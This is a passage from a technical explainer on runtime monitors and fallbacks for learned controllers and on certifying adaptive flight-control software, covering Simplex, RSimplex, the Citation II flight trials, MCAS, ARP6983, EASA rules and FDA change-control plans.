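Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out of the pendulum's monitor to save time. They argue that the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they never saw the pendulum jump past the boundary. But they tested one network, and a later candidate might issue more violent commands.

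The candidate can also be late. In 10,000 measurements, the pendulum's network took up to 3.98 milliseconds to produce an action, nearly the whole 4-millisecond control period. The monitor therefore also switches to the fallback if no fresh command has arrived.

### When the plant changes

The fallback's proof is only valid for the plant in its model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, address this by adding a second monitor, which compares the plant's motion with the model's prediction. If the model is $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, the discrepancy is

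$$\sigma = \dot x - (Ax + Bu).$$

The monitor estimates a smoothed version of $\sigma$ and switches to the fallback if the estimate exceeds what normal model error could cause. Since $u$ is the command the plant received, a bad command does not affect the estimate.

In simulations of an aircraft, this monitor detected a physical failure within 0.2 seconds in 99.9% of 5,000 runs. It missed a failure that caused very rapid vibrations, because smoothing removed them. It also did not detect when the candidate's software broke down and issued random commands, because the aircraft responded to them exactly as the model predicted. The ordinary monitor still protects the aircraft in both cases, because it switches when the state reaches the edge of the safe region. However, the new monitor often reacts to a damaged aircraft long before that point.

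Early detection does not help if the fallback cannot control the damaged plant. Wang and colleagues therefore design a fallback that estimates the discrepancy and partly cancels it. They prove that the plant stays within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the path that an undamaged plant would follow, and they shrink the recoverable region by $\varepsilon$ to allow for this error. Tolerating worse failures increases $\varepsilon$, which eventually leaves no recoverable region. The proof requires a known upper limit on the discrepancy and assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, so it does not cover worn brakes.

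A monitor of this type can detect a change only once it affects the motion. A wet road makes little difference to a car that holds its speed, so the monitor sees a discrepancy only when the fallback starts to brake. If that happens at 42 m and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it hits the other car at 8 m/s. A rain sensor could give earlier warning. Engineers could also compute the region for wet roads from the start, but the fallback would then take over at 52 m, which is too cautious on most days.

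### The cost of intervening

A cautious monitor also takes control away from good candidates, so the upgrade brings little benefit. Nesti and colleagues kept the rover's side zones narrow because wider ones would have triggered constant stops in a corridor only 2 m across. In a simulation by Maderbacher and colleagues, control switched rapidly back and forth between the fallback and a candidate that kept two water tanks as full as possible.

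Extending the recoverable region reduces unnecessary interventions but takes computing time. In 15,000 cycles of the racing car, the fallback intervened 123 times when the tool extended the region in small pieces and 268 times when the tool tried larger pieces, which are harder to prove safe. But using small pieces required 2,945 extensions, compared with 803 for the larger ones.

Bansal and colleagues try to avoid overriding the learned software. When an action fails the check, their safety layer sends the violated constraint back to the learned software, which proposes another action. The safety layer overrides only if the second proposal also fails. The guarantee is unaffected because the second proposal has to pass the same check. They also let the safety layer use the lane markings that the learned software detects. Certification standards normally prohibit this, but Bansal and colleagues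 derive conditions under which it does not weaken the guarantee.

A delivery robot could pass every collision check and still fail its mission by taking a detour that leaves it without enough battery to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises existing filters for concentrating on local safety. Its own monitor checks whether a command leaves enough of the mission's budget to reach the remaining checkpoints.

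### A good record can belong to the monitor

If a monitor corrects every mistake, the plant's safety record is weak evidence that the candidate would be safe without the monitor. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum while a filter replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's. The networks learned from the replacement action and received no penalty for the one they had proposed. Without the filter, they proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, on average after about 15 of the 500 steps. Networks that had been penalized for their bad proposals completed all 1,000 runs.

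The filtered networks had never learned to be safe, so this experiment is not direct evidence of forgetting. But forgetting would be just as hard to notice. If retraining makes a car's controller brake later and later, the fallback brakes in its place and there are still no collisions. Engineers might then relax the monitor because it seems overcautious, and only then discover that the controller no longer brakes in time.

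Engineers can record what the candidate proposed as well as what the plant did. A rising rate of interventions by the monitor is an early warning, although a low rate may only mean that dangerous situations have been rare. Engineers can also run each new version in a simulator without the monitor, as Phan and colleagues did. SafeAdapt goes beyond these checks by limiting the network's weights so that the network's own choices stay safe on the old task.

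### What to recheck after an update

RSimplex has two monitors. One checks the safety property by testing whether the plant is about to leave the region from which the fallback can keep it safe. The other checks whether the plant still behaves like the model, as the proof assumes. Engineers can monitor other assumptions in the same way, such as those about the time between decisions, the size of sensor errors or the range of speeds.

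Simplex is appealing because a new candidate needs no new safety proof, provided the update leaves the fallback, the sensors, the timing and the plant unchanged. For example, a larger network that shares a processor with the monitor might slow the monitor from ten decisions per second to two. At 20 m/s, the fallback would then have to take over at 50 m, and a monitor that still switched at 42 m would act too late, even though its code had not changed. Waymo's school bus fault arose in a similar way.

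The assumption monitor can also become outdated. Suppose engineers proved the current controller safe on dry roads at up to 30 m/s, and the monitor tracks grip and speed. If the proof for the candidate also assumes that the car ahead never brakes hard, the old monitor will not raise an alarm when that car does.

An assumption may concern the candidate itself. Nesti and colleagues justified the rover's narrow side zones partly on the grounds that the network's output layer cannot command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack raised that limit to 2 m/s, and the rover still completed its run. An ordinary update could also raise the limit, and one successful run at the higher speed does not show that the zones are still wide enough.

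## Certifying systems that keep learning

An aircraft maker needs a regulator to agree that an update has left its safety evidence intact, because the regulator has to approve the software and approves one fixed version. If the controller keeps learning in service, the version in use soon differs from the approved one. Mili, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Towards the verification and validation of online learning systems* (2004) that traditional testing and proof cannot certify such systems, because both rely on assumptions that these systems do not meet.

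### What the approval refers to

Makers of airborne software normally follow DO-178, an industry standard that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, accepts as a way to get approval. Developers write down what the software must do, derive a design and code from those requirements, and test the code against them. They also record which requirement each piece of code serves (traceability) and which parts of the code the tests run (coverage).

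*Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008), a NASA study, reviews 25 items in DO-178B, the edition then in force, and marks six as harder for adaptive controllers. The six include the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases.

Requirements are harder to write because the usual measures are meant for a controller that stays the same. For a fixed controller, engineers can require a gain margin, which is the factor by which the loop's gain can grow before the loop becomes unstable. Jacklin considers such margins meaningless for an adaptive controller because it changes its own gains in flight. The requirements have to specify instead how fast the controller must learn and how poorly the aircraft may fly while it learns.

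Testing is difficult for different reasons. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016), in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, point out that a learned parameter can take infinitely many values even within a limited range. The correct output of a test is also hard to specify, because it depends on what the system has learned so far.

Tests can cover all of a controller's code without showing whether the controller is stable. Suppose one line of code multiplies a car's speed error by a gain $k$ to get an acceleration. A single test that runs this line gives 100% coverage, whatever the value of $k$. But if the loop has a delay of one second, it is stable with a gain of 1 and unstable with a gain of 2.

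Learning in service does little to weaken traceability, and Jacklin does not list it among the harder items. The learning algorithm's code stays the same and still traces to its requirements. Only the learned numbers change, and nobody can trace those to a requirement even in a frozen network. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of aviation's technical standards, lists this as a gap for machine learning in general.

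### Learning the right thing in time

The most important gap on Jacklin's list is that there is no procedure for verifying that a learning algorithm reaches the right values quickly enough. A Lyapunov proof can show that the algorithm eventually reaches them, but not how soon, and a damaged aircraft may have little time to recover. The proof also requires the aircraft's equations of motion, which change when the aircraft is damaged.

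Simulation can measure the speed of learning, but the number of runs needed grows very fast with the number of parameters. Trying five values for each of three parameters takes 125 runs. With 20 parameters it takes about 95 trillion, which would occupy a thousand computers for 3,000 years at one run per second each. NASA has developed tools that search for the unstable combinations instead of trying them all, but a search can miss some.

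An adaptive controller can also learn wrong values when operation is smooth, because its inputs may be too small for the sensor to measure their effect accurately. Suppose one degree of elevator changes an aircraft's pitch rate by 1 degree per second, and the sensor is accurate to within 0.02 degrees per second. If the controller moves the elevator by a full degree, it estimates the effect at between 0.98 and 1.02. In smooth flight it may move the elevator by only 0.01 degrees. The measured change is then between −0.01 and 0.03, so the estimate is between −1 and 3. If the estimate is negative, the controller will move the elevator the wrong way at the next disturbance.

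Engineers can keep the controls moving slightly so that the system always has something to learn from, but this makes the flight less steady. They can also switch learning off when the error is small. Jacklin notes that such fixes are difficult to verify analytically, although they are fairly easy to simulate.

Airliners already use a limited kind of adaptation called gain scheduling. Engineers work out a set of gains for each combination of conditions such as speed and altitude, and the computer selects the set that fits the current conditions. Each set is an ordinary fixed controller, so engineers can test it as one. This works as long as they can list the conditions in advance, which they cannot do for every way a wing might break.

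### The FAA's study of adaptive systems

The FAA commissioned Wilkinson and colleagues, from Honeywell and NASA, to find out whether its existing certification process could handle systems that keep learning. Their report, which is not FAA policy, concludes that the regulations could stay largely unchanged, but that certification could no longer rely mainly on testing.

One recommendation is to start with a safety case, a structured argument that the whole system is safe, and use it to derive limits on learning. Each learned parameter would have to stay within a range that engineers have verified. If a parameter left its range, or if learning became unstable, a monitor would detect this and a fallback would take over, much as in Simplex. The system would also need rules for when learning may start, and a gradual handover so that starting it does not jolt the aircraft.

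Limiting a learned parameter's range still leaves infinitely many values inside it. For ordinary inputs, testers divide the possible values into groups that the software should treat alike, and test a few from each. Wilkinson and colleagues say no such method exists for learned parameters, nor does any measure of how much of the range the tests have covered. They therefore rely on mathematical proof for the whole range. They worked through DO-178's objectives for one example flight controller but ran out of resources before finishing, and they recommend trying the approach on a real system.

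### Monitors for a learning F-15

Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues, in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, built monitors for a NASA flight controller containing a neural network that learns during flight. The network was meant to help an F-15 fighter recover from damage. The team tested the monitors on simulator data.

The first monitor detects unfamiliar data. It takes measurements from normal flight, transforms them, and finds the smallest sphere that encloses them, with centre $a$ and radius $R$. A new measurement $z$ counts as normal if

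$$\|z - a\|^2 \le R^2.$$

Someone has to choose how far outside the sphere a point may fall before the alarm sounds. Liu and colleagues based their boundary on 40 seconds of normal flight.

The second monitor tracks the learning itself by computing four numbers that measure how badly the network's internal map fits the incoming data. These numbers behave like a Lyapunov function if they fall as the network learns.

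The simulator then locked one half of the tail at 3 degrees. The first monitor reported the data as abnormal, and the four numbers jumped. They fell back towards zero within about 50 readings, or 2.5 seconds. When the aircraft instead lost half the surface of one aileron, the recovery took longer.

These results come from two failures in one simulator, and the stability monitor covered only one of the controller's five learning networks. A low reading shows only that the network has fitted the recent data. The pilot may still be unable to fly the aircraft. The reading is highest in the seconds after the damage, when the aircraft most needs the network's help, so a rule that disconnects the network whenever the reading is high would often disconnect it then.

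### A passenger jet that learned in flight

In 2022 and 2023, researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology let a learning controller fly a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) describe the tests as the first of their kind on an aircraft certified to Europe's rules for large aeroplanes.

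The controller starts with no model of the aircraft. For the first 20 seconds it moves the control surfaces in a set pattern and fits a simple model of how small changes carry over from one instant to the next:

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F_t\,\Delta x_t + G_t\,\Delta u_t.$$

Here $x$ is the aircraft's motion, $u$ is the position of the control surfaces, and $F_t$ and $G_t$ are the numbers the controller learns. The controller then uses reinforcement learning to estimate how much future error each action would cause, and chooses actions that keep this error low. In the first successful flights, the learned numbers stayed fixed after this training. From August 2023, the controller kept learning as it flew.

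Each update to the model multiplies the weight of older data by about 0.996, so at 1,000 updates per second a measurement loses half its influence in 0.17 seconds. Anyone who wanted to approve "the version in service" would have to specify the time of that version to a fraction of a second.

Konatala and colleagues checked the learning procedure instead of any one controller it produces. They varied eight properties of a simulated aircraft, such as its balance and the strength of its controls, and used a search algorithm to look for the combination that made the controller's sideways steering worst. They then retuned the learning settings for that case. They varied the properties by at most 10%, so a badly damaged aircraft could fall well outside the range they checked.

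They list 36 flight trials, of which seven did not meet the specifications.

| Campaign | Trials | Failed | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 8 | 4 | Model learned with the wrong sign (twice), oscillation, departure from level flight |
| August 2023 | 13 | 1 | Departure from level flight after too short a learning phase |
| December 2023 | 15 | 2 | Flaps moved to 40° and back while the controller was learning |

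The improvement is real, but the last row needs qualifying. The controller coped when the crew lowered the landing gear or moved the flaps to 15 degrees and back during the flight. It failed both times they tried the full flap sequence, to 40 degrees and back. Konatala and colleagues still count the requirement to adapt to different configurations as met.

They did not test four of their 15 requirements: rejecting turbulence, limiting overshoot and similar errors, handling qualities, and coping with an engine failure, even though fault tolerance was the reason for building the controller. They had also planned a hardware-in-the-loop test before the flights, but the aircraft model it needed was not available. The tests show that learning in flight can work on a real aircraft in calm conditions, but they are far from enough evidence for certification.

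### The rules in December 2026

Jacklin wrote in 2008 that the FAA had not approved any adaptive flight controller of this kind for civil airspace, and Konatala and colleagues reported the same in 2024. In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and calls for a different assurance method for each. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA also warns in the roadmap that a system may adapt in ways that make it less safe.

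SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the first industry standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The first issue covers only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that ends before the system enters service. Their committee excludes online learning to limit risk. It considers a deployed model to be ordinary software, which either qualifies or does not.

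The standard also excludes functions whose failure would be most dangerous, even if the model is frozen. Aviation software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The new standard goes no higher than C, the level for "major" failures, so it would normally exclude a main flight controller, which is level A.

The committee had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

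EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, is moving in the same order. Its non-binding *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first formal rules for those two levels. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposed rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and that a second proposal will follow for particular areas of aviation.

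EASA (2026) has since released a draft that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present. Consultation on the draft closed in August. Including reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in service, because engineers can train a controller this way and freeze it before the first flight.

### MCAS: a limit rose and the assessment did not follow

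Engineers can also change a system beyond what its safety assessment covered, even when it has no learning algorithm. MCAS was a function in the flight-control software of Boeing's 737 MAX that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first design was for tight turns at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees.

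In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight, dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change, and that key FAA certification engineers did not know about it. An international panel of aviation authorities had found in 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

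The tail moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so MCAS reached the old limit in about 2 seconds and the new one in about 9. A crew that hesitated faced four times as much movement. The limit also applied to each activation separately, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the crew corrected it. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from one of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors set MCAS off repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

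Impact analysis is the standard safeguard against this kind of drift. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, requires it before engineers change safety software, whether during development or after release. Engineers must work out which hazards and which parts of the software the change could affect, then return to the earliest development step it affects and repeat the steps that follow. The equivalent in aviation is ARP-4754A, a set of guidelines for developing aircraft systems. According to Wilkinson and colleagues' summary of the guidelines, an impact analysis must cover how a modification affects the original safety assessments, and engineers must confirm or update the analysis after testing.

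For MCAS, a proper analysis would have reopened at least these questions:

| Change | Question |
|---|---|
| Limit raised from 0.6° to 2.5° | Is unintended activation still only a "major" failure, as Boeing had rated it for normal flight? |
| G-force condition dropped | Can one faulty sensor now trigger it? |
| Extension to low speed | Can a crew recover soon after take-off, with other alarms sounding? |

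Reconsidering whether a system is still safe after a change does not guarantee the right answer. The FAA said in 2019 that the change had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect what was considered the most critical phase of flight, which was at higher cruising speeds. Somebody had therefore considered the impact, at least briefly, and reached the wrong conclusion. The NTSB also found that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended activation had left out the faulty sensor, so the pilots never had to deal with the alarms that a false reading sets off at the same time.

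The "major" rating corresponds to level C, the highest that the new standard will accept, so the standard could cover a machine-learning function misrated as badly as MCAS was.

Impact analysis is even harder for a retrained network, because engineers have no list of affected states to start from. They could instead repeat the whole assessment for one new version a year, but not for a controller that changes every second.

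### Approving the changes in advance

Regulators can avoid a fresh review of every update by approving a set of future changes together with the first version. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has had explicit legal authority to do this since December 2022. It calls the document a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025. The plan has three parts:

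- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It says whether people or the software itself will carry them out, and whether all devices will change in the same way.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, including the results that a new version must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

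For example, the maker of a program that finds strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanner models. If a retrained version meets the agreed accuracy, the maker can release it without a new application. The maker has to apply again if it wants the program to look for tumours as well, because that changes what the program is for.

A plan's effectiveness depends on its tests. A protocol that compares each version only with the previous one would allow bio-creep, in which small losses in performance accumulate over successive updates.

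The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn in service, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

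The European rule offers limited protection because many providers of high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves. In those cases, no outsider has to agree that the foreseen changes are safe, whereas the FDA reviews each plan. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

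An aircraft maker cannot rely on the rule directly in any case. The Act leaves aviation to separate regulations and requires only that future aviation rules take account of the Act's core requirements, in Chapter III, Section 2. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the outline of its rule-making task, refers to that section, but the rule on foreseen changes is in Section 5. For systems that learn in service, Section 2 requires only that providers control feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later training data. EASA could still write its own rule on foreseen changes.

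### Frozen versions or an approved envelope

The best argument for permitting only frozen versions is that engineers can find out what went wrong after an incident. If 1,000 aircraft run the same software, an incident on one shows what the others would do in the same situation, and one correction fixes them all. If each aircraft had learned from its own flights, engineers would have 1,000 different controllers to investigate, and the one involved in the incident would probably have changed again before anyone looked at it. With frozen versions, engineers can still train the next version on data from service and submit it for approval.

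An aircraft still changes after its controller is frozen, because parts wear and sometimes break. The evidence for a frozen controller applies to an aircraft in the condition its designers assumed, so after serious damage the approved version has no more evidence behind it than an adaptive one. Freezing also leaves a known fault in the controller in service until a corrected version is approved.

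The alternative is to let the controller adapt inside an approved envelope while a monitor enforces the limits. This is most convincing where one proof covers everything inside the envelope. For the car that closes at 20 m/s and makes ten decisions per second, a regulator could allow the learner to start full braking anywhere between 43 and 60 m. The braking calculation covers every point in that range, so an update would need review only if it slowed the software.

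The main objection is that someone has to set the envelope in advance, while adaptive flight control is justified by the need to handle events that nobody foresaw. A limit calculated for an intact aircraft may block a correction needed to save a damaged one, but a wider limit may allow a learner's mistake to crash an intact aircraft. Engineers do not yet have the coverage methods that might help them determine how wide is too wide. There will also be commercial and technical pressure to widen the limit, as there was when 0.6 degrees proved too little for MCAS at low speed.

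The FDA's plans avoid much of this difficulty because most updates under them are discrete. The maker trains a new version, freezes it and tests it before releasing it. The same process could probably work for aircraft software updated between flights. It would not help the Citation's controller, which has to learn within seconds of a failure. Neither the FAA nor EASA has yet published a route to approval for that use.
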